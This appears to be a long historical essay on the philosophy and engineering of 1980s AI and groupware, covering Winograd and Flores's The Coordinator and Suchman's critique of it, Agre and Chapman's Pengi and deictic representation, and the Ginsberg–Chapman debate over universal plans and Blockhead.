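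Winograd made a more persuasive case for the approach with an example that did not involve building a system. He took it from Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward, where nurses checked several overlapping records of each patient's medicines against one another. On one fairly quiet day, the check lasted from 9:30 a.m. until 1:25 p.m., although the nurses spent at most 30 minutes of that time on it. Most of those 30 minutes went into small conversations that the records prompted, in which the nurses agreed on changes to a medicine, remembered a missed test or found out why a drug had not arrived. An analyst looking for efficient flows of information would automate the check, and Winograd warned that this could eliminate the conversations without anyone having decided to. A good observer might have noticed their role without a theory, but Winograd's perspective at least gives a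 designer a reason to look for it.

### What happened in offices

Nearly half a million copies of The Coordinator were reportedly in use by 1990. This is weak evidence for the theory, because people could use the program for ordinary mail. Winograd and Flores wrote that managers of large software projects reported much higher productivity, but they were promoting the program and did not compare these projects with anything else.

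Independent accounts were less favorable. *Groupware in practice* (Bullen and Bennett, 1990) examined people's experience at work with groupware, or software for groups. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman of Xerox cited this research and a 1986 field experiment by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that users "selectively appropriate and ignore aspects of the system". In her 1993 conference paper, *Do Categories Have Politics?*, she suggested that any success might be due to this adaptability rather than to the coherence of the theory. If so, people found the program useful for mail and ignored much of the philosophy.

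But the theory may not be to blame for the disappointing results. Grudin (1994), in *Groupware and Social Dynamics*, attributed many expensive failures in group software to developers' poor understanding of the special demands it makes on them and on its users. The Coordinator was one of many such products, most of which had nothing to do with speech acts. To find out what the Coordinator's categories contributed, someone would have needed to compare it with a similar mail program that lacked them, in similar offices.

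Flores and colleagues, who designed the program, found that it worked best where people were confident of their position and knew which requests they could safely decline. Winograd later reported much greater success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He thought people were more likely to resent an explicit structure if their work had previously had little structure. Engineering change orders already involve forms, approvals and deadlines. The theory was meant to apply wherever people work together, but the software worked best where they had already organized their work in much the way it required.

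Politeness caused difficulties too. When programmers adapted The Coordinator for Italy, they learned to avoid the local word for "request" because "only the government requests", while other people "invite". Flores and colleagues also acknowledged that the labels made it hard to suggest something tentatively and see how a colleague reacted. They wrote that the "free-form" option only partly solved this, because once requests have their own label, a message without it can suggest that the sender isn't asking for anything.

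### Suchman's charge and Winograd's reply

Suchman argued that software based on speech-act theory carries "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". She began with a finding from researchers who analyze recorded conversations, that hearers' responses help shape what a speaker means as the talk unfolds. The Coordinator instead made one person fix the meaning in advance by selecting a label. It also kept a record that others could later use to hold that person to account.

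She then asked who gets to choose the categories. The sociologist Harvey Sacks had studied young drivers who called themselves hotrodders and enforced their own standards for who counted as one. Adults classed them as teenagers, and Sacks saw their own name for themselves as an act of resistance. Suchman thought office workers also had rich ways of describing their dealings with one another, which computer scientists then replaced with a few universal types. She compared the new scheme to the military drill described by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, in which an authority trains soldiers' bodies to move as it wishes.

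Suchman's best evidence came from the designers' own publications. Flores and colleagues had promised to help people manage their work in a less "panicked, confused atmosphere", but they also said they were designing mainly for offices with stable lines of authority. She concluded that The Coordinator was "a tool for the reproduction of an established social order". This evidence shows whose needs the design suited, but not that the program made anyone more obedient. The field reports she cited suggest that many users ignored the parts they disliked.

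The journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* published a version of her paper in 1994 with a reply. In the reply, *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) denied that he and Flores had tried to give a complete account of human conversation. Their question was "How do you design to augment people's capacity to act?" He argued that computer programs need explicit categories, and that a useful set of categories does not stop people from describing the same events in other ways, just as dance notation does not stop them from studying dance without it.

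Winograd's main argument was an analogy with bookkeeping. His grandfather had run a small business by putting money into his pocket and taking it out, which worked until the business grew. Larger organizations adopt a standard form for their accounts so that people who have never met can understand them. Winograd thought the same was true of promises, because nobody could coordinate 10,000 employees around the world by relying on personal acquaintance.

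The bookkeeping analogy explains why an organization might want explicit records, but it also supports Suchman's argument. Winograd says his grandfather became a little more cautious about employees pocketing money, and the tax authorities later wanted more than his memory of what he had earned. In both cases, the records served people who were checking on someone else. Money also comes in units that everyone counts the same way, whereas a hint to a colleague may be useful because nobody has decided whether it is a request. The analogy therefore doesn't settle when people should have to make their commitments explicit.

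Winograd conceded much of this. He agreed that explicit records of commitments suit some organizations better than others, that designers can represent people's work successfully only if those people take part, and that it is dangerous to think any representation captures everything that matters to them. By then, Action Technologies was selling a graphical tool meant to let people describe their own workflows. The remaining dispute was mostly about who would control these descriptions in practice, and a method for involving employees does not give them the power to refuse the result.

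### Whether the philosophy changed AI

In the mid-1990s, Agre and Winograd each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than his rhetoric made them sound. Winograd was working outside AI by then, while Agre's programs were part of it. Agre later wrote that they had both been right, and that this did not discredit either project. He thought that any alternative to established technical methods was bound to be an incremental advance, and that the philosophical criticism was a contribution in its own right.

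The Coordinator supports Agre's side of the exchange. Programmers had long used diagrams of numbered states to control what a machine could do next, and databases routinely retrieved records by status. Winograd and Flores's contribution was to track promises rather than messages or documents. This new use of familiar techniques visibly changed what users could ask the program to show them, but it gave AI researchers no new method for the problems they were working on.

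Winograd's criticism of AI was partly a technical diagnosis of the kind Agre wanted, but he responded by changing fields. *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?*, in strategy+business, quotes the technology writer John Markoff, who called him "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI". He founded Stanford's graduate program in human–computer interaction and advised his student Larry Page to work on web search, which led to Google. His departure may have discouraged some researchers, but it did not lead AI laboratories to build different programs.

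The ideas had more effect on the study of software for groups. Suchman, who opposed the approach, wrote that speech-act theory had become a dominant framework there for thinking about communication. *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*, a set of textbook teaching slides (Dix, Finlay and colleagues, 1993), presents The Coordinator as a structured mail system whose users must fit their messages to the conversation diagram. Companies also used later workflow software based on the same theory for routine tasks such as hiring, and could do so without any interest in philosophy. But the cycle of request, promise and completion that these companies adopted owes far more to Searle than to Heidegger.

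Peter Jones, in the design magazine *Interactions*, found it ironic that critics called the approach socially deterministic when it had begun as a critique of rationalist AI. Flores and colleagues already knew that people called programs like theirs "missionary software". They replied that users would reject, ignore or subvert software that someone tried to impose on them, and they preferred to call theirs educational. The reply is plausible for confident managers but much less so for people who cannot safely refuse the software.

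Agre worried about philosophers who claim authority over engineers. Here the engineers had adopted the philosophy themselves, and their users had the least say. A clerk whose employer installed The Coordinator had to choose a label before asking a colleague for anything, whereas an AI researcher who disliked Winograd and Flores's book could ignore it.

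## Pengi: a game-playing program built on ideas from Heidegger

Winograd responded to the criticism of AI by leaving the field. Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT's AI Laboratory in the 1980s, stayed and tried to write a different kind of program. Their best-known program, Pengi, played a video game without making plans or keeping a model of the game. Heidegger influenced how Pengi represented things, but the work began with Agre's notes on his own housework.

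### The notebooks

Agre was interested in planning research, so he set out to collect examples of planning from real life. He later recalled filling his notebook with small episodes from washing the dishes or taking out the trash, in as much detail as he could remember. He made up names for whatever seemed to bear on a technical question. A "hassle", for instance, was a small problem that kept recurring in a routine, such as silverware sliding toward the garbage disposal. After writing up one hassle, he began noticing similar ones in other activities without trying. He called the method "intermediation" because it worked best with names at an intermediate level of abstraction. He kept it up for a couple of years, and what he saw looked less and less like the planning he had learned about in class.

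In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) described leaving his coat on a file cabinet outside his office one winter morning and tossing the door shut behind him. The door did not slam, because an edge of the coat had caught in the frame. The same thing happened the next day, but he knew the reason at once. On the third day he moved the coat out of the way as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put it down well clear of the door. Over the four days, the remedy moved earlier in the routine. Agre used the term "dynamic" for a regularity like this in how someone interacts with their surroundings. In another dynamic, people put the bowls they use back on top of the stack, so the ones nobody uses sink to the bottom. The cook benefits from this order without having to represent it.

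Agre concluded from such observations that programmers should build the simplest machine that could take part in the patterns they had observed, a rule he called machinery parsimony. A cook who can look at the eggs does not need an internal record of how well beaten they are. Researchers who felt they needed a new mechanism should therefore first observe what people do.

Agre's notebooks are weak evidence about people in general, since they contain only his recollections of his own days. He did not offer them as proof. He wrote, "You don't have to believe the stories if you don't want to," and added that the final test of an engineering proposal is whether it works.

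By this time Agre had intuitions that he could explain to almost nobody except Chapman. He looked to AI's critics for a way to express them, and Dreyfus and Suchman started him reading *Being and Time* and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's studies of everyday life. He found both impenetrable while he read each sentence as the specification of a mechanism, but made progress when he began to read them as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like. By his own account, the intuitions came from the notebooks, and the philosophy and sociology gave him an established vocabulary for them.

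In an early paper, which Chapman reproduces on his website Meaningness, the two students also argued that abstract reasoning develops out of concrete activity. Many AI researchers had started with puzzles and proofs, but Agre and Chapman thought it made more sense to start with everyday activities such as making breakfast.

### Running arguments

Agre's first program based on this work was RA, which moved simulated blocks like those in Sussman's puzzle. RA worked out afresh at each moment what to do, instead of constructing a plan and then carrying it out. It did this through what Agre called a running argument, an idea he dated to 1985. Some rules proposed actions and others raised objections, and RA took an action if no objection to it stood. In Sussman's puzzle, one rule might propose picking up A and another might object that C is on top of it. The objection lapses once C is on the table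 and returns if someone puts C back.

The drawback is that so much reasoning takes a lot of computation. The Stanford Research Institute group had considered having its robot make a whole new plan after every step, but rejected the idea for this reason. Agre's solution was dependency maintenance, which records the reasons for each conclusion. When a block moves, the program revises only the conclusions that depended on where that block was. When a familiar situation recurs, the program uses the recorded reasons to go straight to the action.

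Agre expected this to be fast enough because, in his view, life is almost wholly routine, so the reasons for acting change little from one moment to the next. The design relied on this claim, since a machine that kept meeting new situations would gain little from its records.

RA also led Agre to doubt the usual way of naming things. A record of reasoning about block A does not apply to block B, even if B is now where A was. Programmers normally solve this by replacing A with a variable that can stand for any block. Agre looked for a way to avoid both names and variables.

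### Deictic representation

Spector's lecture notes, *Situated Activity*, list facts that a conventional program might store about the game Pengi played: BLOCK-213 is a block, it is at position (427, 991), and it is next to BEE-23. The name BLOCK-213 refers to the same block wherever the player is and whatever the player does. Agre called this kind of representation objective. To use it, a program has to find out which block is BLOCK-213 and keep track of it. Programs in simulated worlds often skipped this work because they used the same names as the simulation. In a kitchen, the work can be hard and pointless. If a roommate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, the program has to determine that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136, even though the distinction doesn't matter for making breakfast.

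A deictic representation picks things out indexically, by their relation to the agent, and functionally, by their role in what the agent is doing. One of Agre's examples is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, which he called an entity. "I" is the indexical part and "drinking from" is the functional part. A fact about an entity, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, is an aspect. These phrases are only labels for the programmer's convenience, and the machine does not store them or break them into words. The machine needs a causal connection to the cup. Agre maintained this connection at his desk by keeping the cup on a coaster a little to his left, looking at it as he reached for it, and putting it back in the same place. A signal inside a machine can register that the cup is empty only if something makes the signal change when the cup becomes empty.

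A rule from the game illustrates the advantage over variables. A programmer might write that, for any bee x and any ice cube y, if y is in line with x and nothing is between them, the player should kick y at x. Before using the rule, the program has to bind the variables, which means finding a particular bee and cube that meet the conditions. With 10 bees and 50 cubes, there are 10 × 50 = 500 possible pairs. A tactic that needs a second cube has 10 × 50 × 49 = 24,500 combinations. A good matching program avoids testing most of them, but it still needs machinery that can attach any value to any variable. Agre wanted to use a network of simple parts with fixed connections, like an electronic circuit. In such a network, having a separate part for every possible pairing soon becomes impractical.

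In the deictic version of the rule, the player should kick the-ice-cube-I-am-considering if it is in line with the-bee-I-am-attacking and nothing is between them. The rule contains no variables, so a programmer can wire it up once, and the same wiring applies when the player turns to another bee. As Spector points out, eliminating variables also avoids the combinatorics of binding them. Because the program does not distinguish between bees, it automatically applies what it can do about one to all the others.

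Pengi still had to choose the bee and the cube. It examined candidate cubes one after another, which needed less circuitry but took more time. Agre thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for anything with a body. A person can drink from only one cup at a time and so needs only one the-cup-I-am-drinking-from.

At an outdoor café, Agre discovered a drawback of thinking about objects in terms of their roles. A breeze lifted his newspaper, so he put his coffee mug on it. A little later he picked up the mug to take a sip, and the paper started to blow away. He had not connected the mug's two roles, as the cup he was drinking from and as the paperweight. A program with a single name for the mug would at least have stored both facts under that name. Agre thought people sometimes learn from such mishaps to notice that two roles belong to one object. Unless a deictic program can learn, its designer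 has to provide for such cases in advance.

Agre wrote that Heidegger's analysis of the world in the third chapter of *Being and Time* influenced deictic representation, and he singled out the concepts of significance and assignment. Assignment is the way a piece of equipment refers beyond itself, as a hammer does to nails. Deictic representation likewise starts with the role a thing plays in an activity. But Heidegger's hammer belongs to a whole workshop, whereas one entity in Pengi had to do with another only where the programmers had connected them with wires. Dreyfus later criticized the program on related grounds.

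Besides his philosophical reasons, Agre avoided variables because he wanted simple machinery. An engineer could share that motive without having read Heidegger.

### The game and the machine

Agre's attempts to put these ideas into a program were too ambitious, and he credited Chapman with saving him by writing Pengi, which played a version of the commercial video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin around a board full of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it, and either side can kick an ice cube, which slides in a straight line and kills any bee or penguin it hits. The bees tend to fly toward the penguin, but they change direction at random every few seconds, so a player who plans a long sequence of moves and sticks to it usually loses.

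Agre and Chapman would have preferred to simulate making breakfast, but could not build a realistic enough simulation. Using the game Pengo instead was Chapman's idea, and Agre took a while to accept it. "Your breakfast is not out to kill you," he wrote. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented their Pengo-playing program as one that acted as if it had plans "without requiring explicit models of the world".

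Pengi had a visual system and a central system. For the visual system, Agre and Chapman adapted a theory by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, who proposed that people answer questions about a scene by combining a small set of basic visual operations. Pengi had about twenty of these operations. Several used markers, which work like a finger kept on a place to find it again. Pengi had six markers, and a marker on a moving object moved with it. One operation put a marker on a moving object near the penguin. Others checked whether two marked objects were in line, whether there was empty space between them, or whether one was moving toward the other.

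The central system was a digital circuit of several hundred logic gates, simple components whose outputs depend on their inputs. An AND gate, for example, turns on only when all its inputs are on. The circuit had no memory, so its output depended only on its current inputs. At each tick of a clock, it received reports from the visual system, including those from the previous tick, because the latest reports alone did not always show which question they answered. Once its signals settled, the circuit sent out commands for the joystick and the kick button, and instructions about where to look next.

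Different parts of the circuit often proposed incompatible actions, and Pengi resolved these conflicts much as RA did. One part could propose an action, and another could object to it under certain conditions. The programmers could also make one action override another, so that taking the first blocked the second. At the start of a game, for example, the circuit used the same visual operation to find the penguin and to find bees, and the programmers gave finding the penguin priority. Once a marker was on the penguin, a standing objection kept the circuit from searching for it again.

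The hardest part of building the central system was handling competition for visual operations. An operation could serve only one purpose per tick, and the circuit often had three uses for it at once. Checking for dangerous bees could wait a tick or two, but not much longer. In some cases Agre and Chapman gave up and supplied a second copy of the operation. Agre explained that they added one such copy because they "didn't have the patience" to work out how the two uses could share a single operation.

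All of this ran as a simulation. The circuit was simulated faithfully down to the individual gates, but the visual system did not analyze an image of the screen. It read the game's own data and worked out what each visual operation would have reported. Agre admitted that this "sweeps some important issues under the rug". The issues were especially important for deictic representation, because the theory depends on a causal connection between the machine and the things around it. In Pengi, the game's data supplied much of that connection.

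### From the first marker to the kick

Suppose the penguin is near the bottom left of the board. An ice cube is above and to the right of it, and a bee is farther right in the same row as the cube. The table shows the attack from the beginning of the game.

| Visual system's report | Circuit's response |
|---|---|
| Marker 0 is not on the penguin | Put marker 0 on the penguin, where it stays for the rest of the game |
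| Marker 2, which keeps moving among nearby moving objects, is on a bee that is closer than the current target | Move marker 1 to this bee, which becomes the new target |
| Marker 3, which keeps moving among nearby ice cubes, is on a cube that passes the tests for a projectile | Compare the positions of the cube, the bee and the penguin |
| The penguin is below the row that the cube and the bee are in | Push the joystick up |
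| The penguin is in line with the cube | Push the joystick right |
| The penguin is next to the cube | Press the kick button |

The cube then slides to the right and hits the bee, if the bee is still there. The tests for a projectile in the third row of the table amount to a short logical formula:

usable = clear path AND NOT sliding AND NOT (bee nearer AND bee approaching)

The path runs from the cube to the bee. The cube must not already be sliding, which would mean that someone had just kicked it. The last part of the formula rules out a cube if the bee is heading for it and is closer to it than the penguin is, since the bee might get there first and kick it at the penguin. Each AND and NOT in the formula corresponds to gates in the circuit.

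Pengi's gates all worked at once, on every tick. Pengi did not store the table or go through it line by line, as it would have with a plan. If a more dangerous bee came near while the penguin was on its way to the cube, marker 1 moved to that bee, and the same wires began to guide an attack on it or an escape from it. If the original bee left the row, the attack stopped, but it could start again later from wherever the penguin was, because Pengi had no half-finished list of steps to repair.

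Pengi's best trick was to attack a bee that had no ice cube in line with it. The penguin kicked one cube so that it slid up against another and stopped in line with the bee, then went around behind the cube it had kicked and kicked it again. Agre and Chapman (1988) noted in *What are plans for?* that a planner might produce four steps: go to the left side of the cube, kick it, go to the top, kick it again. Pengi made the first kick after using its visual operations to trace where the cube would slide and what would stop it. It made the second only because a cube was now in line with a bee, and would have done the same if a bee had kicked the cube there.

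Agre and Chapman stressed that improvising includes having ideas about what may happen next, because another AI researcher had read them as denying this. Pengi did look ahead, by tracing possible events on the current board. But Agre wrote that he and Chapman had foreseen the two-cube trick when they built the circuit. Pengi could detect when the trick would work, but its programmers had worked out that it was worth looking for. The example therefore shows that a machine can carry out a tactic of several steps without a stored plan, but not that such a machine could invent the tactic.

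### What Pengi did without and could not do

Pengi had no plans, no names for individual bees or cubes, no pattern matcher and no general way of simulating the future. Its lack of memory is less impressive than it sounds, because its markers kept some information from one tick to the next. Marker 1 stayed on the current target, and the circuit could often reconstruct what it had been doing from the markers' positions. Still, six markers hold far less information than a continually updated description of every object on the board.

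Agre reported that Pengi won from time to time and was a little better at the game than he was. Chapman was an expert and played in subtler ways that neither of them could describe well enough to build in. In his thesis, Agre compared Pengi with a conventional planner by explaining how each would perform the two-cube trick. This comparison shows how the designs differ, but not which would win more games. Chapman and the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg publicly disputed whether the approach could work for harder tasks, and Chapman replied to Ginsberg in *Penguins Can Make Cake*.

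Pengi could not learn, so it depended on the game never changing. If the bees had started flying in a substantially different way, it could not have formed the new representations it needed. It also could not recognize a particular bee once it had moved its marker elsewhere. Agre replied that human players can hardly do so either, and that in ordinary life people keep track of one among many similar things by marking it or putting it in a special place. That is a good defense of Pengi as a model of someone playing Pengo, but Pengo gives the player no way to label a bee or set it apart.

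Pengi also could not use a recipe, a map or a piece of advice. Agre thought that a harder game might require a player to consult a plan, perhaps one in ordinary language. He and Chapman regarded such a plan as a communication that its user has to interpret, like directions to a friend's house, and they had begun to study how people advise each other during video games. In *Representation and indexicality*, Agre (1997) again granted that people use many representations, from cookbooks to talking to themselves, but he doubted the theory that people relate to things by means of mental representations of them. Pengi did not help to decide how much of human life that theory gets wrong, because it did nothing that requires an aid such as a cookbook.

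### The view from above

A few years later, Agre decided that Pengi still relied on the assumptions he was criticizing. He observed that both RA and Pengi viewed their worlds from above. The simulated agent was in effect infinitely far away from the action, except for the one instrument it used to move things, which was a cartoon hand in RA and the penguin in Pengi. Diagrams in AI papers usually show a scene from this angle, and he thought they made it seem natural for an agent to have a representation of everything around it.

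The old assumption was fairly easy to find in RA, because the blocks came with names. It was subtler in Pengi, whose visual system did not automatically represent the whole board. But the whole board was always in view, and Pengi had no body that would put some things within reach and others behind its back. Almost anything on the board might matter at any time, because a bee could kick an ice cube from far away. Pengi usually managed by concentrating on what was closest to the penguin. To keep track of one particular bee, however, it had to follow that bee continuously across the screen, which Agre compared to RA's use of names to keep track of blocks. Deictic representation was supposed to make fixed identities unnecessary, but in practice a marker that never left its bee did much the same job as a name.

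Agre had noticed part of this problem in his thesis, where he wrote that Pengi "stands transfixed in front of its video screen". He had also seen that Pengo was an awkward test of his ideas. His notebooks were about a person in familiar places where most things stay put, and he had argued that such places allow simple machinery. Pengo was partly like this, since its rules never changed and its ice cubes usually stayed where they were. But the bees moved partly at random, and keeping track of them was the main difficulty for both Pengi and human players. The game therefore left the notebooks' central claim, that people can rely on helpful and stable surroundings, largely untested.

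Agre concluded that Pengi "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped", though he did not consider either program a failure. He thought both had introduced methods that might last, and other researchers later used one of them, deictic representation, in programs that learn. He also thought alternatives are hard to build because a new method can't run by itself. Its inventor has to combine it with existing methods, which may pull it back toward the old approach. Chapman and Agre had changed how a program chose its actions, but they still needed a world for it to act in, and they built that world in the usual way.

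## Was Pengi feasible, was it new, and did it need the philosophy?

Pengi won some of its games without plans or a model of the board, and AI researchers disagreed about how much that proved. Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford argued that the same approach would need impossibly large machines for tasks that call for thought. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Pengi was an ordinary AI program described in unusual terms. Rodney Brooks, who worked in the same MIT laboratory as Agre and Chapman, was building robots that also worked without plans or central world models, but he took nothing from Heidegger.

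### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg mainly criticized Marcel Schoppers, who had proposed giving a robot a ready response to every situation it might meet. Schoppers called this set of responses a universal plan. Ginsberg defined it as a function from situations to actions, so that the robot reads its sensors, looks up the matching action and performs it. He set aside how to find the right responses and asked how much machinery it would take to store them.

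Suppose a player has two yes-or-no sensors, one for whether a bee is near and one for whether an ice cube is in line with it, and two possible actions, kick and wait. The sensors can report 2 × 2 = 4 situations. A complete table assigns one of the two actions to each situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables. With n sensors there are 2^n situations, and with k actions the number of possible tables is

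k^(2^n)

Singling out one table from that many takes 2^n × log₂ k bits. A few tables have much shorter descriptions, such as "always wait", but there are too few short descriptions for most tables to have one. Whatever code the designer chooses, fewer than one table in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than 2^n × log₂ k.

| Sensors | Situations | Bits for a typical table with 8 actions |
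|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 3.1 million |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 3.8 × 10³⁰ |

The table for 20 sensors takes up about 400 kilobytes, which a personal computer of the time could hold. The table for 100 sensors would weigh about 76 metric tons if each bit were a single carbon atom.

Ginsberg applied the argument to circuits of logic gates, the kind of machine Pengi simulated. Suppose a circuit has *g* gates, *n* sensors and *a* output wires. Each gate can be one of 16 types, and each gate's two inputs and each output wire can come from any gate or sensor. That gives at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) circuits. There can be a circuit for every table only if the number of gates grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg added that settling for roughly correct actions does not help, because even a circuit that decides only whether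 to act has the same problem.

He classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that always recommends an action but sometimes a poor one. He found this entirely reasonable for a video game. But he thought that a machine that only looks up its next action cannot do better on a hard problem by thinking longer, as a person can.

### Chapman's reply

Chapman answered in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. He accepted the mathematics, having used similar arguments against conventional planners, but objected that the argument was not specific to action. It gives the size of a circuit for an arbitrary function, and would also prove that no machine can see, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most of those images never occur and the rest fall into manageable categories. Chapman expected the same to be true of the relation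 between what an agent perceives and what it should do. He was certainly right about vision, as neural networks now recognize objects in images with millions of pixels.

Ginsberg had foreseen this reply. He agreed that some universal plans might need few gates, but said that anyone relying on this had to show why it held for the tasks they cared about. He also noticed that a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates, so his argument seemed to rule out planners too. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do and that a program could presumably copy them, though he admitted that this was delicate. In effect he was relying on structure, as Chapman did. If a short program can find the right action in every situation, the program is a short description of the table, so the table is not typical.

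A short program may still be too slow. An enormous decision tree can supply the next action quickly, while a small planner that works out a whole plan at every step and uses only the first action may take extremely long. About ten years later, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström noted in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that the debate had not settled the question rigorously. They proved that no universal plan can be small and fast for all problems of the kind STRIPS worked on and still reach every reachable goal, unless the polynomial hierarchy of problem classes collapses, which few computer scientists expect. This supports Ginsberg about planning problems in general. The theorem does not apply to Chapman's claim, which was about everyday activity, a special case he took to be much easier.

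Chapman's other reply was that Pengi had a memory. A universal plan prescribes the same action whenever the sensor readings are the same, but Pengi's action also depended on where its markers already were. Chapman cited the vision researcher John Tsotsos, who had shown that a circuit with no memory needs exponentially many parts to analyze an image if there are no limits on what might appear in front of it. A small amount of memory reduces this to a number proportional to the number of pixels. One drawback is that the machine takes longer, because it has to look at one thing after another.

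### Blockhead

Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan must specify an action for each. Nils Nilsson, who co-developed STRIPS, had written a universal plan for this problem. But Ginsberg pointed out that Nilsson had given it special sensors. They reported how much of "fruitcake" was already in place and which block to move first to clear another, which left little for the circuit to work out.

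Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, ways. Its central circuit had 152 gates. Blockhead's visual system was a small part of Pengi's. The circuit could use it to move a marker onto another marker, a fixed distance in some direction, to the next object in some direction, or to any place with a given property, such as a block with an "e" on it. The visual system reported whether each marker was on a block, on the table or in empty space, which letter was on the block, and when two markers were in the same place.

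Suppose the stack to copy is the one farthest to the right and spells "fruitcake" from top to bottom. Blockhead puts a marker on any block it finds, moves the marker down one block at a time until it reaches the table, and then moves it back up onto the lowest block. Next it jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to jump to. The marker is now on the "e" at the bottom of the stack.

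Blockhead then finds another "e", marks it, and moves another marker from there to the top of the block's pile. If the two markers don't coincide, something is on top of the "e", so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the "e" is clear, Blockhead sets it down as the base of the new stack and moves its original marker up to the "k". It repeats this for each letter and stops when the original marker reaches empty space.

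The circuit is small because it ignores nearly everything that distinguishes one arrangement from another. It does not matter which blocks are on top of the "e", since they will all end up on the table. A conventional program would record facts such as block 648 being on block 1673, and would then have to reason about all of them. Chapman concluded that in concrete activity "representation mostly just gets in the way".

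The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which could find an "e" among 45 blocks in a single operation. As in Pengi, it did this by reading the simulation's own data. Chapman argued that the operations were still realistic because there was evidence that human vision has all of them except letter recognition, and he said that colors would work just as well as letters. His answer is better than Nilsson's, because none of Blockhead's visual operations is specific to the fruitcake problem and they would be equally useful for other tasks.

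But Chapman had solved the stacking problem before Blockhead started. He saw that building from the bottom up and putting anything in the way on the table always works. This procedure also avoids the difficulty in Sussman's puzzle. Blockhead shows that a task with an astronomical number of situations may need only a tiny circuit if someone has already found a simple way to do it.

Ginsberg developed a harder example from one of Schoppers's. Someone is trying to put two blocks together while a baby keeps moving the first block away. After a few rounds, a person will stop putting it back and try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on whose baby it is. Blockhead worked because Chapman knew in advance which few features of the scene mattered, but nobody knows that in the baby example. This is the problem of relevance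 that Dreyfus had raised against symbolic AI, and it is just as hard for a program built by people who had learned from him.

### Where the exchange ended

Ginsberg began his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), with a distinction he thought they all accepted. Some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others are caches, which cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He expected Chapman to object to the word "plan" but thought Chapman's reply supported the distinction.

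Schoppers had defended his own method as a cache that trades storage space for speed (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, 1989), and he favored using more space than Ginsberg would. Ginsberg had already granted that a designer can prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, so they were arguing partly about how much to store.

Agre's earlier program RA resembled a cache, since it recorded its own reasoning and reused it. Pengi's circuit instead contained the results of Agre's and Chapman's thinking, and the program could not add to them. Ginsberg had originally concluded that a machine that cannot stop and think is permanently limited by what its designers put in, and this applies to Pengi. Chapman partly agreed. He called Pengi's inability to improve with practice one of the best criticisms of the program, but he considered the limitation specific to Pengi and hoped that later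 programs would learn.

Chapman also accepted that many tasks require plans, but he dismissed the obvious compromise, a planner joined to a fast reactive system, as a combination of the worst features of both. Later work counts against him. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) described Navlab, a robot vehicle that had driven a half-mile suburban route with three intersections. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's example kept the vehicle on the road, and a navigator with a map took over when the vehicle had to choose a turn. It needed both parts because the network could not choose turns to reach a destination and the map did not help it stay between the curbs.

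### Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol

Vera and Simon wrote mainly to answer people who said that intelligent action does not depend on symbols. They grouped Winograd, Flores and Suchman with Agre and Chapman under the name "situated action". Simon had a stake in the question because he and Newell had built their careers on the hypothesis that intelligence is the work of physical symbol systems. Dreyfus had been attacking that hypothesis since 1965.

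Vera and Simon defined symbols as patterns. A system must be able to compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. A pattern is a symbol if it can designate something, meaning the system can use it to access an object and affect the object or be affected by it. A physical symbol system has a memory for symbols, processes that turn sensory stimuli into symbols, and processes that turn symbols into movement. The symbols need not be words, and nobody needs to be conscious of them.

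Vera and Simon wrote that "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is "a perfectly good symbol" by this definition. Agre and Chapman had stressed that such an expression refers to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon replied that this is equally true of "this" and "she", which nobody considers nonsymbolic. They also argued that because Pengi did not physically mark the bees, a marker must be something inside Pengi that stands for a place or an object outside.

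Agre and Chapman could accept much of this, since they had called their own idea deictic representation. They had claimed that Pengi needed no explicit model of its world, and a marker on one bee is not a model of the world. Vera and Simon often wrote as if Agre and Chapman had claimed that Pengi had no representations at all. This was somewhat understandable, because other writers had come close to saying that people have none.

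### An older program that looked before each move

Vera and Simon had better evidence than their definition. In the 1970s, Simon had published a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a pile of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive. It moves everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the rest on top of it. Moving the smaller pile is the same problem with one fewer disk. A program that works this way keeps a list of unfinished goals and can generate all its moves without checking the pegs. If somebody secretly moves a disk, the program cannot recover.

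In Simon's alternative, which he called a perceptual strategy, the program first finds the largest disk not yet on the goal peg. If that disk cannot move, the program finds the largest disk in the way and makes moving that one its goal. It checks the pegs again before every move, so it can start from any position and resume after an interruption. Vera and Simon pointed out that "the largest blocking disk" identifies a disk by its role in the task, much as Pengi's expressions identified bees and cubes.

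| | Recursive strategy | Perceptual strategy | Pengi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a list of unfinished goals | Yes | No, only the current goal | No |
| Looks at the situation before each move | No | Yes | Yes |
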